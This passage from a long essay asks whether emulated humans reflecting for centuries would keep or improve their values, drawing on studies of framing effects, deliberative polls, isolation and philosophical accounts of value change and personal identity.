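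Armstrong's example poses a difficulty for a suggestion that Christiano later made in a comment on Carlsmith's 2021 essay. Almost any process of reflection can produce a mind that approves of the process, so Christiano hoped to proceed in small steps, with each stage endorsing the next. Armstrong's seven selves did that. But Christiano thought small steps would help with the most obvious problems, such as the risk of extinction, and then quickly lose their value, leaving people with hard questions about which kinds of reflection are best.

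Several readers objected that some of Armstrong's steps are bad arguments. Valuing everything worthwhile just means valuing everything valuable, which is circular. A vague boundary does not make everything on either side of it equal, just as noon is not dark because night has no exact start. A more intelligent Armstrong ought to notice such errors. This is a fair criticism of this sequence, but a mind that reflects for centuries takes a great many steps, and it would need to catch nearly every bad argument that it found appealing.

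Lukas Gloor raised a different objection. He imagined a white man in the eighteenth century who refuses to support rights for black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. The man would be right about where the reasoning led, but that would not be a good reason to stop. So even if a conclusion would horrify today's Armstrong, that does not show it is mistaken, at least until he has heard the arguments for it.

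In reply, Yudkowsky proposed showing the sequence to the AI as an example of how extrapolation should not work. He then imagined the AI asking him which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule prohibited it. Another reader continued the dialogue, with the human asking the AI to make him smart enough to answer and the AI asking which ways of doing so are safe. One participant proposed that the first self debate the last without deception, and that the last self's values count only if the first was persuaded. He admitted that under this rule, a racist who was never persuaded would remain a racist.

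### Is rough agreement enough?

More recent arguments tend to require less than convergence. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, an essay from spring 2026, applies extrapolated volition to one person at a time. Its author rejects moral realism as a premise and allows that humans might diverge radically as they reflect. But he guesses that the great majority of people, including dictators, would choose a world full of flourishing beings if they were wiser and had everything they needed. He argues that much of a dictator's cruelty comes from what the dictator has to do to stay in power, and that without that pressure, the dictator's affection for his friends and sense of beauty would count for more.

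On this view, people could reach thousands of different endpoints, nearly all acceptable. Critics replied that some people enjoy dominating others for its own sake, and would want somebody to dominate even in paradise. A zealot might first believe that sinners should suffer because God wills it, then lose his faith but keep the belief as his idea of justice. The author was about 90% or more confident in Putin's case. That is a judgement of character, since nobody has observed anyone reflect under such conditions.

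Values that people reached by careful reflection might also be hard to recognize as human. Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. The patterns are probably not conscious, and the larger Carlsmith can explain their appeal only by vaguely comparing them to happiness and abstract jazz. Even if every copy of Carlsmith came to value the same patterns, which would be the strictest kind of convergence within one person, he would still have to decide whether to trust their judgment. People disagree about whether such strangeness is a fault. According to the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* from April 2026, some think a great future has to stay recognizably human in its values, and others think it would have to be radically different.

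People who never agree can still bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect only partial convergence, and they think trade is the most likely way to reach a very good future. One group might shape the Milky Way as it liked while another took the more distant galaxies, and each could get nearly everything it wanted. MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he now puts it at 5 to 10%. But bargaining works badly if several groups all want as much of the universe as they can get, and a ruthless group could extort the others by threatening to create whatever they most hate. Emulations whose values had drifted apart could bargain with each other, but a lone emulation with the final say over everything would have nobody to bargain with.

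## What happens to people who reflect for years, alone or in closed groups?

Professional philosophers spend decades on the kind of thinking that Christiano's virtual human would have to do. If long reflection frees people from the influence of accidents such as the order in which they see two cases, philosophers should be less influenced by them than other people are.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two versions of the trolley problem and rated the act in each from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In one, called Switch, somebody saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other, somebody saves the five by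 pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path or by pulling a lever that drops a person there. Participants who read Switch first rated it 3.2 on average, slightly better than neutral. Those who read it second rated it 4.2, slightly worse than neutral, apparently because some of their disapproval of the other act carried over.

The philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two acts the same when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second.

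Wording had an even larger effect. Participants also read about a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people, and chose between a programme with a guaranteed result and a gamble. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 79% did when the same outcomes were described as deaths. Philosophers who already knew about this effect were no better at resisting it.

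Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This didn't reduce either effect. It was a weak test of reflection, because this group typically spent only 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds for the others. The specialists' years of earlier thought were a better test, but they made no visible difference either. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed the findings.

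General principles may be harder to sway. In an earlier study by the same researchers, the order of the cases affected whether philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing them as a side effect. In 2015 they found no such effect. The order in which a philosopher meets two cases clearly affects her verdicts on them that day, but the evidence that it changes her principles in a lasting way is mixed, and path dependence over centuries would require lasting changes.

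### Eleven years in the same profession

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020 (the PhilPapers surveys). Among people who answered both times, the balance of opinion on most questions moved by less than two percentage points. It moved most on the trolley problem, where the share who would divert the trolley fell from 75% to 67% and the share who would not rose from 6% to 11%. Support for consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, fell from 29% to 24%. Part of that fall may be because the 2020 survey made it easier to endorse several answers.

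Bourget and Chalmers thought this tended to confirm the impression that philosophers seldom change their minds. But their figures show only net change, so, like the group averages discussed earlier, they can hide individual changes that cancel out. Philosophers also have reputations tied to their published views, so they may be more reluctant to change their minds than an emulation with no career to protect.

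The surveys show little agreement on the largest questions. Among all respondents in 2020, 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, which bases morality on duties, 31% towards consequentialism, and 37% towards virtue ethics, which bases it on good character (some chose more than one). The respondents have read one another's arguments for most of their working lives. Their disagreement doesn't rule out convergence after a thousand years, but we shouldn't expect it within the first few decades of a run.

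### What discussion does to a group

An imitation that reflects with others might do better than one that reflects alone, though much depends on who the others are. James Fishkin, a political scientist, has spent decades running deliberative polls, in which a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, discusses the issues for a weekend and answers again. In September 2019, 523 registered voters met in Dallas for one called America in One Room. They read briefing papers with arguments on both sides, talked in groups of about 13 with a trained moderator, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another.

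Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe large shifts. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans' average support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 7.05 to 4.72. Democrats' support also fell, from 3.30 to 2.39, but the gap between the parties shrank by more than a third. Republicans who had started at 10 ended at 6.49 on average. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because nobody can rise above 10 and people who give the most extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time. But a control group of 844 people, who answered the same questions and stayed at home, hardly changed. The parties moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most, but not on the Green New Deal, a plan for heavy public investment in renewable energy.

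Most of this did not last. Ten months later, participants had moved much of the way back. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) found that the remaining change in policy views seemed to disappear when compared with the control group's. Participants' feelings about the other party had also mostly reverted after a year, according to PolicyEd, an educational site. In a later poll on election reform, Republican support for online voter registration rose from 30% to 48% over a weekend, then fell to 38% three months later.

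Voting was a surprising exception. A year after the Dallas weekend, the participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a lasting increase in political engagement. If so, the weekend affected how seriously people took politics more than it affected their positions.

They attribute the reversion to fading memories and people's return to their usual friends and news. An emulation would have no usual friends or news to return to unless someone provided them. Views it formed in a sealed setting might therefore last much longer, whether wise or not.

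#### When discussion makes people more extreme

In other experiments, discussion pushed people further apart. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie gathered 63 citizens of Colorado. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and people from conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in separate groups. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. This is group polarization, the tendency of people who lean the same way to move further in that direction after talking with one another.

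One common explanation is that when a group leans one way, most of the arguments its members hear favour that side, which gives them new reasons for what they already thought. The other is that people compare themselves with those around them and don't want to seem less committed. Sunstein (2009) adds that when a group cuts itself off, its members can dismiss what outsiders know and think, so nothing interrupts the process as they keep talking. He thinks terrorist networks often work this way, which fits the role of fellow believers in Kruglanski's account of radicalization.

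Fishkin's polls differ from the Colorado experiment in several ways at once. The groups are mixed, the briefing papers are balanced, the moderators conceal their own views and participants give their final answers confidentially. Confidentiality alone can't be enough to stop groups from becoming more extreme, because Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike.

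The rules of discussion seem to matter a lot, even when everyone starts on the same side. In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), people with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant after a structured discussion with others who shared those attitudes, much as they did in mixed groups. Another Finnish experiment sorted people by their attitude to a linguistic minority, then randomly assigned each like-minded group to talk freely or to follow rules about listening and giving reasons. The groups that talked freely became more extreme, and the rules prevented this. Because the assignment was random, this is better evidence about the effect of rules than a comparison between Dallas and Colorado.

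Group polarization is not inevitable. An analysis of 21 deliberative polls, covering 2,601 group-issue pairs, found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become more extreme or more uniform. Opinions may also change for good reasons, which measures of extremity and uniformity don't capture. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments.

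Christiano's virtual human could fill his community with copies of himself, which would make it extremely like-minded. At first the copies would have little to teach each other, since they would all know the same arguments. After a year of separate reading they would have new arguments to share, but only ones that had persuaded someone of the same temperament. Balanced briefing papers and strict rules might help, but the copies would have to write the papers and enforce the rules themselves.

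### What long isolation does

Solitary confinement is the closest thing to being alone with one's thoughts for years. In 1983, the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian described 14 isolated prisoners in Massachusetts. Many had panic attacks, hallucinations or trouble concentrating. The psychologist Craig Haney later interviewed 100 randomly chosen prisoners in isolation at Pelican Bay in California. Most felt close to a breakdown, and about two-fifths reported hallucinations.

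Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues found much less harm when they tested 247 Colorado prisoners repeatedly over a year. On average, those in isolation did not deteriorate more than the comparison groups. Critics object that the study relied heavily on prisoners' own reports, and that some of the comparison prisoners had also spent time in isolation. All of this research concerns mood, symptoms and clear thinking, so it shows that isolation can make people unwell, but not whether it changes what they care about.

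Albert Woodfox is one of the few people whose values during very long isolation are on record. He joined the Black Panthers, a revolutionary Black political party, in the early 1970s and then spent more than four decades in solitary confinement in Louisiana. In the memoir he published after his 2016 release, he credited the party's principles with keeping him going. His values were remarkably stable, though the evidence is one exceptional man's account of himself. Unlike a comfortable emulation with no visitors, he also stayed in touch with two fellow Panthers and had an injustice to fight.

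People who spend the winter at Antarctic research stations have company, but for months nobody can arrive or leave. They often sleep badly and become irritable, and about 5% of those in one American study developed a psychiatric disorder. Alexander Stahn and colleagues (2019) scanned the brains of nine people before and after 14 months at a German station, and found that part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, had shrunk by about 7%. These findings, too, are about mood and cognition. An emulation's designers could prevent the shrinkage by editing the simulated brain, but loneliness and boredom might be harder to remove without changing the person.

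The longest space simulation was Mars-500, in which six men lived in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow for 520 days in 2010 and 2011. Mathias Basner and colleagues tracked their sleep, mood, alertness and conflicts. One man reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, and another developed lasting insomnia. Two showed no disturbance. The crew reported five times as many conflicts with mission control as among themselves. This could be an early sign of a closed group turning against outsiders, or simply the result of taking orders from people who were not confined.

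During this programme's 105-day rehearsal in 2009, Gro Sandal, Hege Bye and Fons van de Vijver regularly asked the six crew members about their own values and how far they thought the crew shared them. The researchers had wondered whether the men would fall into groupthink, but found no evidence of it. If anything, the men thought their values were growing less alike. In the last 35 days, when they had more freedom to run the mission, they blamed more of the tension on differences over pleasure, tradition and concern for others. A study of six people over fifteen weeks can't establish much, but it is a counterexample to the idea that any closed group soon starts to think alike.

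#### People who choose to withdraw

Contemplatives are the best evidence that long withdrawal can go well. In the Shamatha Project, led by the neuroscientist Clifford Saron, 60 people spent three months meditating for hours a day. Their attention improved, and those who kept practising retained some of the improvement seven years later. The researchers also measured well-being and emotion, which are closer to values but not the same. The volunteers had chosen the retreat and already believed in the practice, so any increase in their devotion to compassion would partly reflect the goals they arrived with.

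Shaun Nichols and colleagues (2018) surveyed Tibetan Buddhist monastics, lay Buddhists, Hindus and Westerners about the self and death. The monastics feared death more than any other group, and were the least willing to give up some of their own life so that a stranger could live longer. The researchers had expected them to be less afraid and more generous, because they denied most firmly that a person has a lasting self, as their tradition teaches.

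The survey compared groups at a single time, so it can't show that monastic life caused the difference. Monastic training often centres on scripture and debate, so the result may not hold for people who have meditated alone for decades. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about judging an imitation's values from its stated philosophy. An emulation might sincerely conclude after a century that the self is an illusion and still be as attached to its own survival as it was before.

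### Armstrong's locked house

Armstrong's warning about letting a copy of himself think for ten thousand years led to a discussion of what surroundings the copy should have. He pointed out that research today has many approaches and institutional cultures, and that feedback from colleagues and the wider world keeps researchers' morality grounded. Most simulation plans remove all this. He wrote that everyone would spot the flaws in a plan to lock AI safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years to see what they came up with, but people become more willing to accept much the same plan once it involves a simulation.

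He expected a simulation to be far stranger than a house. Its designers could control more, but that might make things worse, because he was not sure how he would react to knowing that his emotions and even his tiredness could be manipulated. He thought such a project might work if psychologists and some anthropologists helped plan it.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI safety, suggested spending the copy's first few years on protection against drift. Armstrong doubted he could manage this unaided. Wei Dai was more worried that a person thinking alone for even a few years would probably go mad. He thought the urgent question was how to set up the social life of a group of virtual humans.

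Research on isolation supports Wei Dai's worry, but less strongly than he stated it. Some prisoners deteriorate badly within months, but others do not, and a prison cell is far crueller than the environment a designer would choose for a copy. The evidence gives less support to his suggestion about the first few years. Philosophers who knew about framing effects were just as vulnerable to them, so a copy that understood value drift well might still drift. It would need a stronger safeguard than awareness, such as a rule that other people enforced.

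Another participant proposed a virtual town whose only inhabitants would be the research team and their friends and families, at least 30 people and ideally a few hundred. An AI would fill in the streets, shops and parks, and it would have to supply thousands of details without using them to influence the people inside. The team would work there for a few years. The participant agreed that any plan with people thinking for much longer than a human lifespan was dangerous.

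A town like this would deal with loneliness much better than with group polarization. Its inhabitants would mostly come from one profession and its social circle, and they would never meet a stranger. High speed makes the obvious remedy, regular contact with outsiders, difficult. At 260 times human speed, the town would wait eleven days for an outsider who took an hour to answer a message, and it would get only one week of outside news every five years. The designers could include people who disagree with the researchers from the start, but after several years together those people might no longer count as outsiders.

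Wei Dai replied that the real world would soon be alien enough to cause drift too, so a virtual environment might be safer. He thought the way to minimize risk was to enter one as soon as possible and keep improving it from there. He agreed that the social side was probably the hardest part, and that it might take more than a small group. His comparison is fair, since people outside a simulation also drift. But outside, many societies drift in different directions and can criticize one another, while a town of a few hundred people has only one culture and no others to point out its mistakes.

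### From months to centuries

Short studies are good at detecting fast failures. If some people start to hallucinate after a few months alone, designers have a strong reason not to run an unmodified emulation alone for three hundred years. Good results are much less informative, because a short study would miss slow change. At a yearly stability of .98, the correlation between the Mars-500 crew's personalities before and after the mission would be about .97, and no questionnaire given to six people could distinguish that from no change.

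Deliberation experiments show which way people first move under given conditions, but not where they would stop. Extrapolating from a short-term shift is also unreliable. The parties' views on refugees moved 1.42 points closer in one weekend, and at that rate they would agree completely before the end of a third weekend, which is implausible.

Rare, sudden reversals of values are even harder to rule out. If an event never happens in *n* person-years of observation, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* a year, at 95% confidence. Suppose none of the six men on Mars-500 had such a reversal. They spent about 8.5 person-years in confinement, so the rate could still be as high as 35% a year. Ruling out a rate above 0.2% a year, the illustrative figure used earlier for sudden changes, would take 1,500 person-years with no cases. That would mean confining more than a thousand people for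 as long as the Mars-500 crew, and we would learn about the rate only for the first seventeen months.

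## How can a good change of values be told from a bad one?

People usually approve of the values they have, so someone whose values have changed will probably call the change an improvement, whatever it was. Their approval therefore proves little. Requiring their earlier self's approval is too strict, because if people could adopt only values they already approved of, nobody could learn that they had been wrong about what matters. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, finds it hard to make sense of the claim that reflection improves values that are already consistent: "by which lights would we judge whether they had been improved?"

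### Four standards and two people

Suppose Thomas grows up in a slaveholding family and believes slavery is natural, but by fifty he wants it abolished. Ruth becomes a nurse because she can't bear to see people in pain, but over thirty years she grows indifferent to it. Nearly everyone today would call Thomas's change good and Ruth's bad, so a sound standard should distinguish the two changes.

The earlier self's approval doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. The young Thomas would have been as appalled by his older self as the young Ruth by hers. Asking for approval more often doesn't help, because Ruth at 41 might accept having slightly thicker skin at 42, and so on each year, until she became someone her young self would be appalled by. Armstrong's seven selves went wrong in the same way.

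The later self's approval doesn't work as a test either, since Thomas is glad he changed and Ruth may be glad that she sleeps at night. Pettigrew describes a case in which such gladness is plainly no guide. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad she didn't have the other, so she can't use her future gladness to decide whether to wait.

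Pettigrew finds two mistakes in the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it". It ignores what the person values now, and it compares the options only by the values the person would have after making that one choice. Suppose a man is choosing between reading a bleak novel and a cheerful one. If he reads the bleak novel, he will rate having read it at 3 and the cheerful alternative at 2. If he reads the cheerful one, he will rate it at 8 and the bleak one at 5. He will be glad of his choice either way, even though the bleak novel leaves him at 3 and the cheerful one at 8. Later regret is no more reliable as a guide. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a woman knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards until the novel no longer met them, so she will regret her choice whether or not she writes it.

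A third standard looks at what caused the change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a study of whether advanced AI could make values permanent, lists the typical causes of change in human goals: physical conditions such as hunger, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Most people trust information and arguments more than the other three. If Thomas changed his mind after reading the memoirs of people who had escaped slavery, and Ruth hardened through exhaustion, this standard judges both changes correctly. But Thomas might instead have changed because he moved to a city where nobody would dine with a slaveholder, and Ruth because she read a clever philosopher who argued that pain is unimportant. The standard would then misjudge both changes, since the resulting values can be better or worse than their cause suggests.

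Somebody also has to decide which causes of change are respectable, and as Carlsmith pointed out, people's preferences about methods conflict too. Still, people can often agree on a process more easily than on its result. The young Thomas might accept that a man should listen to enslaved people before judging slavery, even though he would reject the conclusion. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that institutions could be stable against everything except "a few endorsed sources of change", such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

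The last standard is agreement with moral truth. If slavery is wrong and suffering matters, this standard gives the right answer about both people. But anyone who already knew the moral truth would have little need for an imitation that reflects for centuries. Overseers could use this standard only on moral questions they were already sure about, which might be enough to catch an imitation that had come to favour torture.

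#### A test from the theory of belief

Pettigrew examines the view that a person's values are beliefs about what is objectively valuable. On this view, a change of values is a change of opinion, so the Reflection Principle might apply to it. Under this principle, people's present confidence in something should equal the average confidence they expect to have later. For example, if a woman is certain that tomorrow she will be 70% confident of rain on Saturday, she should be 70% confident now.

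In one of Pettigrew's examples, Effie is 20 and rates life as a soldier at 5. She thinks that by 30 she is equally likely to rate it at 8.2 or 1.8. The average is 5, so her present rating already takes account of everything she expects to learn. Fernando, by contrast, wants to give part of his pension to charity, but he knows that by the time he retires he will want his children to have it. If he thought his older self would simply be better informed, he should start favouring his children now. If he is unwilling to, he evidently does not expect the change to come from learning.

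This gives designers a way to spot some suspect changes in advance. Older adults tend to care more than young ones about security and tradition. If designers expect an emulation's values to change in the same way, but see no reason to adopt those priorities now, they should doubt that the change will reflect a discovery. The test catches only predictable changes, though. Effie would still pass if a coin toss determined her values. Pettigrew himself rejects the underlying view because it requires a single correct set of values for everyone.

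### Three signs of unwanted drift

Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution that stores its goals in minds, either emulations or AI systems, and consults them on difficult cases. These minds have to learn about a case before they can judge it, and what they learn might change their values. Finnveden and colleagues give three reasons to suspect that such a change has happened. They use "drift" only for unwanted changes, whereas value drift in the broad sense also includes improvements.

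One sign of a bad change is that the mind's new wishes obviously contradict values it originally stated clearly. If Ruth had written at 25 that she would never ignore a patient in pain, her later conduct would plainly break her word. This sign is the easiest to check and the hardest to dispute, but people state few of their values so clearly. Ruth might have written only that she wanted to be a good nurse, and at 55 she could sincerely claim that she was one. By this sign, Thomas's change would also look bad if he had once sworn to defend slavery.

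Another sign that a change of values may be bad is that a less-informed version of the mind would reject the new values. This sign is present if some short, faithful summary of what the better-informed version wants, or of how it reasoned, would convince the less-informed version that the other had broken a rule the less-informed version never wanted broken. The institution could use limited AI systems to search for such summaries, or let the less-informed version question the other at length. This could reveal that Ruth's values had changed for the worse even if she had never written anything down, because her younger self would recognize what she had lost.

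A summary can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a young doctor believes that she must always save life, and later comes to respect patients who refuse treatment. The summary "You will let people die whom you could have saved" is true and might horrify her, while one that included the patients' reasons might not. A system that searches for a summary that provokes a rejection is likely to find the one without the reasons. And no summary, however fair, would help a young Thomas who was certain that slavery must never end. The restriction to rules that a person never wanted broken helps a little, since many people hold their prejudices less firmly than that.

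The last sign is that the mind's conclusion depends on the order in which it heard the arguments, or on something else it agrees should not matter. To check, the institution could wake many copies of the original, brief each one differently and compare their answers. Unlike the other two signs, this one does not favour the original values. If every copy of the young Thomas came to oppose slavery, whatever it read first, his change would pass this test.

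But if the same exhausting work made every copy of Ruth indifferent, they would all agree, and her change would pass too. The comparison detects path dependence, and a bad influence that affects every copy equally produces none. The comparison can also raise false alarms. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers judged the trolley problem differently depending on which version they read first. This happened within a few minutes, probably without any change in their values. Their judgement was unsettled, which is a reason to distrust a verdict but poor evidence that anyone's values have drifted.

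Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the methods they describe for preventing drift could also block changes that come from reflection and learning. They hope many people would want those changes.

### Working towards a value one does not have yet

An earlier self might reasonably want to change in ways that its present values do not support. Callard's idea of aspiration, the gradual effort to acquire a value one only dimly understands, allows for this. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, explains it through two of her examples, students in a music class whom he calls Brad and Jane. Both want a good grade, and Brad would be content with that alone. Jane also wants to appreciate music, though she can't yet say what is so good about it and may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. She would refuse any shortcut to the grade that didn't help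 her appreciate music.

Callard thinks Jane acts on a special kind of reason, a "proleptic" one. Part of it, such as the grade or the chocolate, appeals to Jane as she is, but only the person she is trying to become will fully understand the rest. *Proleptic Reasons* (Callard 2016) argues that learning to value something new cannot be explained as satisfying values one already has. If so, overseers who approved only changes that served an imitation's existing values would forbid some reasonable ones.

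Aspiration often distinguishes a change like Thomas's from one like Ruth's. Perhaps Thomas felt uneasy at a slave auction and kept going to abolitionist meetings, although the speakers annoyed him, because he suspected they saw something he had missed. Ruth was not trying to become indifferent. But people can also work towards a bad change. A surgeon might train herself to mind her patients' pain less, so that her hands stay steady, and end up as cold as Ruth. Callard holds that nobody can aspire to bad values, such as a gangster's. On that view the surgeon's change was not aspiration, but we could tell this only if we already knew that her coldness was bad, so aspiration cannot replace a judgement about the values themselves.

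Katsafanas doubts that anyone needs proleptic reasons. He used to detest running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and meeting a challenge, so he kept at it and came to love running for its own sake. At each stage he had ordinary reasons to run, and those reasons changed as he got fitter and noticed new pleasures. He also points out that people seldom fully understand their goals, even when arguing with a friend. Another review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard's aspirants have no real desire for what they pursue, only an intellectual respect for it. These objections to Callard's explanation don't undermine the claim that a person can sensibly work towards a new value, and Katsafanas's running is a good example.

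Katsafanas also notices that all of Callard's aspirants have someone to follow. Jane can listen to people who already love music and see what it does for them. But an emulation in its fourth century might be drawn to a value nobody had ever held. It would have no one to learn from, and its overseers would have no example of how a life guided by that value turns out.

### Letting past and future selves vote

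The weighted average that Pettigrew recommends for choices such as entering a monastery treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. Suppose Aneri can become a conservation officer, which she rates at 6 and always will, or a police officer, which she rates at 2 but would rate at 18 once the job had changed her. If *w* is the weight she gives to her future self, she should join the police when

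2 × (1 − *w*) + 18 × *w* > 6,

that is, when *w* is more than a quarter.

Pettigrew finds very few rational limits on these weights, but he thinks people may reasonably give less weight to selves whose values are far from their own. Fernando could therefore sign a binding agreement to give part of his pension to charity, even though he knows he will later object. If his older self wanted the money even more fiercely, its values would be further from his, so it would get less weight, and the stronger desire alone would not settle the decision in its favor.

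The values of past selves may also count. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the example of Blandine, who for years gave up time with her friends to practise music and study, but has suddenly lost interest in music and wants to be a physicist. Her place at university depends on work her past selves did for the sake of music. Pettigrew argues that she may give their wishes some weight, and that people who benefit from certain kinds of sacrifice are obliged to. By the same reasoning, an emulation might be obliged to give some weight to the values of the person who was scanned.

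This scheme works less well over a very long run. If every year of life had equal weight, then after a thousand subjective years the forty years before a scan would carry less than 4% of the total. Pettigrew denies that rationality requires equal weights, partly because equal weights could alienate people from their own decisions. But if closeness of values sets the weights, each later self will reset them according to its own values. If Ruth had become indifferent, she would give little weight to her earlier, kind self.

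The distance between a person's old and new values also doesn't show whether the new ones are better. The young Thomas would discount the values of the abolitionist he was going to become, just as the young Ruth would discount those of the indifferent person she would become. Pettigrew's method can help people decide what to do when they expect their values to change, but it was never meant to show whether the change would be for the better.

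### Changes in means and changes in ends

Some AI safety writers draw a simpler line, between means and ultimate ends. They think changes in a person's means are good, because they come from learning how to get what the person wants, and changes in ultimate ends are bad. One can find an end by asking why a person wants something until the only answer left is that they just do. People with settled ends have a reason to protect them, since a future self with different ends would work for something else.

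This rule gets both cases right if Thomas always wanted people to flourish but believed that the people his family owned were barely human. Once he knew them better, he dropped the false belief, and his ends stayed the same. Ruth stopped caring about suffering itself, so her ends changed. But perhaps Thomas had never doubted that enslaved people were human and could suffer, and did not care. Then his ends changed too, and the rule would count the change as bad.

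Human motives are also hard to sort into means and ends. People drink to stay alive, which makes drinking a means, yet someone who knows he is dying still asks for water. Some people take drugs to reduce their appetite because they want to be healthier, deliberately weakening one desire for the sake of another. Means can become ends. For example, Katsafanas took up running for the fresh air and came to love the running itself. An emulation might at first guard its records because its research depends on them, and two centuries later value the records more than the research. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that human values are spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If they are right, there may be no definite list of ends to protect.

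Ends also depend on concepts, and learning can change what a concept covers. Suppose an emulation of Ruth works among simulated patients and gradually decides that they feel nothing. It still says that suffering matters, so it seems that only a belief has changed, but it now ignores patients who scream. Its overseers could show a copy of it strong evidence that the patients do feel pain. If the copy starts caring for them again, it has kept its old end. If it accepts the evidence and still ignores them, its values have changed, even if it still says that suffering matters.

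## Would the mind after centuries still be the person who was copied?

An emulation's values might improve by every standard, and its overseers might still be unsure whether those values belonged to the person who was copied. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two ways a mind at one time can be linked to a mind at another, which makes this question easier to discuss.

Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering one's wedding, carrying out a plan made last spring, or still having the temper one had at twenty. It comes in degrees because a person can have many or few such links to the past. Parfit called connectedness strong if there are at least half as many links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an unbroken chain of overlapping strong connections. An old man can be continuous with a boy he has no direct links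 to, as long as each day in between was strongly connected to the next.

A very long life can therefore keep continuity while losing connectedness. Suppose a mind's links to any given day fade evenly and are gone after 137 years, or about 50,000 days. It loses only one link in 50,000 from one day to the next, so consecutive days remain strongly connected. But after 68 years, half the links to the first day are gone. An emulation like this that ran for five centuries would be continuous with the original throughout, but for more than three and a half of those centuries it would have no direct connection to her.

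### Lewis's Methuselah

The figure of 137 years comes from the philosopher David Lewis's 1976 essay "Survival and Identity". The essay discusses Methuselah, who lives for 969 years in the Bible. In Lewis's version, new memories crowd out old ones, and by the age of 220 Methuselah has lost almost all of the opinions and character he had at 90.

Lewis wanted to keep both the claim that continuity and connectedness are what matter in survival and the common-sense view that identity is what matters, though the two seem to conflict. He thought of a person as a series of stages, each being the person during a short period. Continuity and connectedness hold between stages, as a course text also called *Survival and Identity* explains, while identity concerns whole people who last through time. Lewis connected the two by defining a person as a set of stages that are all suitably related to one another,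 and that includes every stage suitably related to all of them.

If stages are suitably related whenever they are no more than 137 years apart, every person in Methuselah's body lasts exactly 137 years. A new person can begin at any moment, so their lives overlap. If Methuselah spends his 300th birthday alone in his room, a person who began when he was 163 is just ending, and another who will last until he is 437 is just beginning. There is also a person for every starting point in between. About 50,000 people are in the room if we count only those who began at a midnight, and infinitely many if we count them all.

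Lewis replied that we often count in another way. If two numbered roads share a stretch of tarmac, a pedestrian who crosses it has crossed one road. In the same way, people who share all their stages on a given day count as one person on that day, so Methuselah is alone in his room. But on this view the man of 300 and the man of 500 are still different people. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) objects to this way of counting. It also notes that the standard psychological theory of identity requires only continuity, so on that theory Methuselah is one person from birth to death.

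Parfit (1976), in *Lewis, Perry, and what matters*, denied that Lewis could keep both claims. Unlike identity, connectedness comes in degrees and can link one person to several later ones. At 300, Methuselah is almost as weakly connected to himself at 164 as to himself at 162. Yet a cut-off of 137 years makes him the same person as he was at 164 but not as he was at 162. Lewis accepted that the exact cut-off was arbitrary. Parfit thought that once we know how many links of each kind remain, we learn nothing more by asking whether this is the same person.

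In his 1971 essay *Personal Identity*, Parfit imagined a similar case, in which beings have bodies that last forever but memories, plans and characters that do not. They could call themselves immortal, but if "I" referred to the whole of such a life, "I did that" would no longer suggest that the speaker remembered doing it or still had a similar character. He thought they would do better to speak of successive selves. If an emulation in its fourth century said "I promised to help strangers," listeners could likewise wrongly assume that it remembered the promise or still had a similar character.

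Copying raises the problem of identity long before any links of memory or values fade. If engineers start a hundred emulations from one scan while the original person is still alive, each begins with nearly all her memories and values, but they cannot all be her. In Parfit's view, each could still have what matters in survival.

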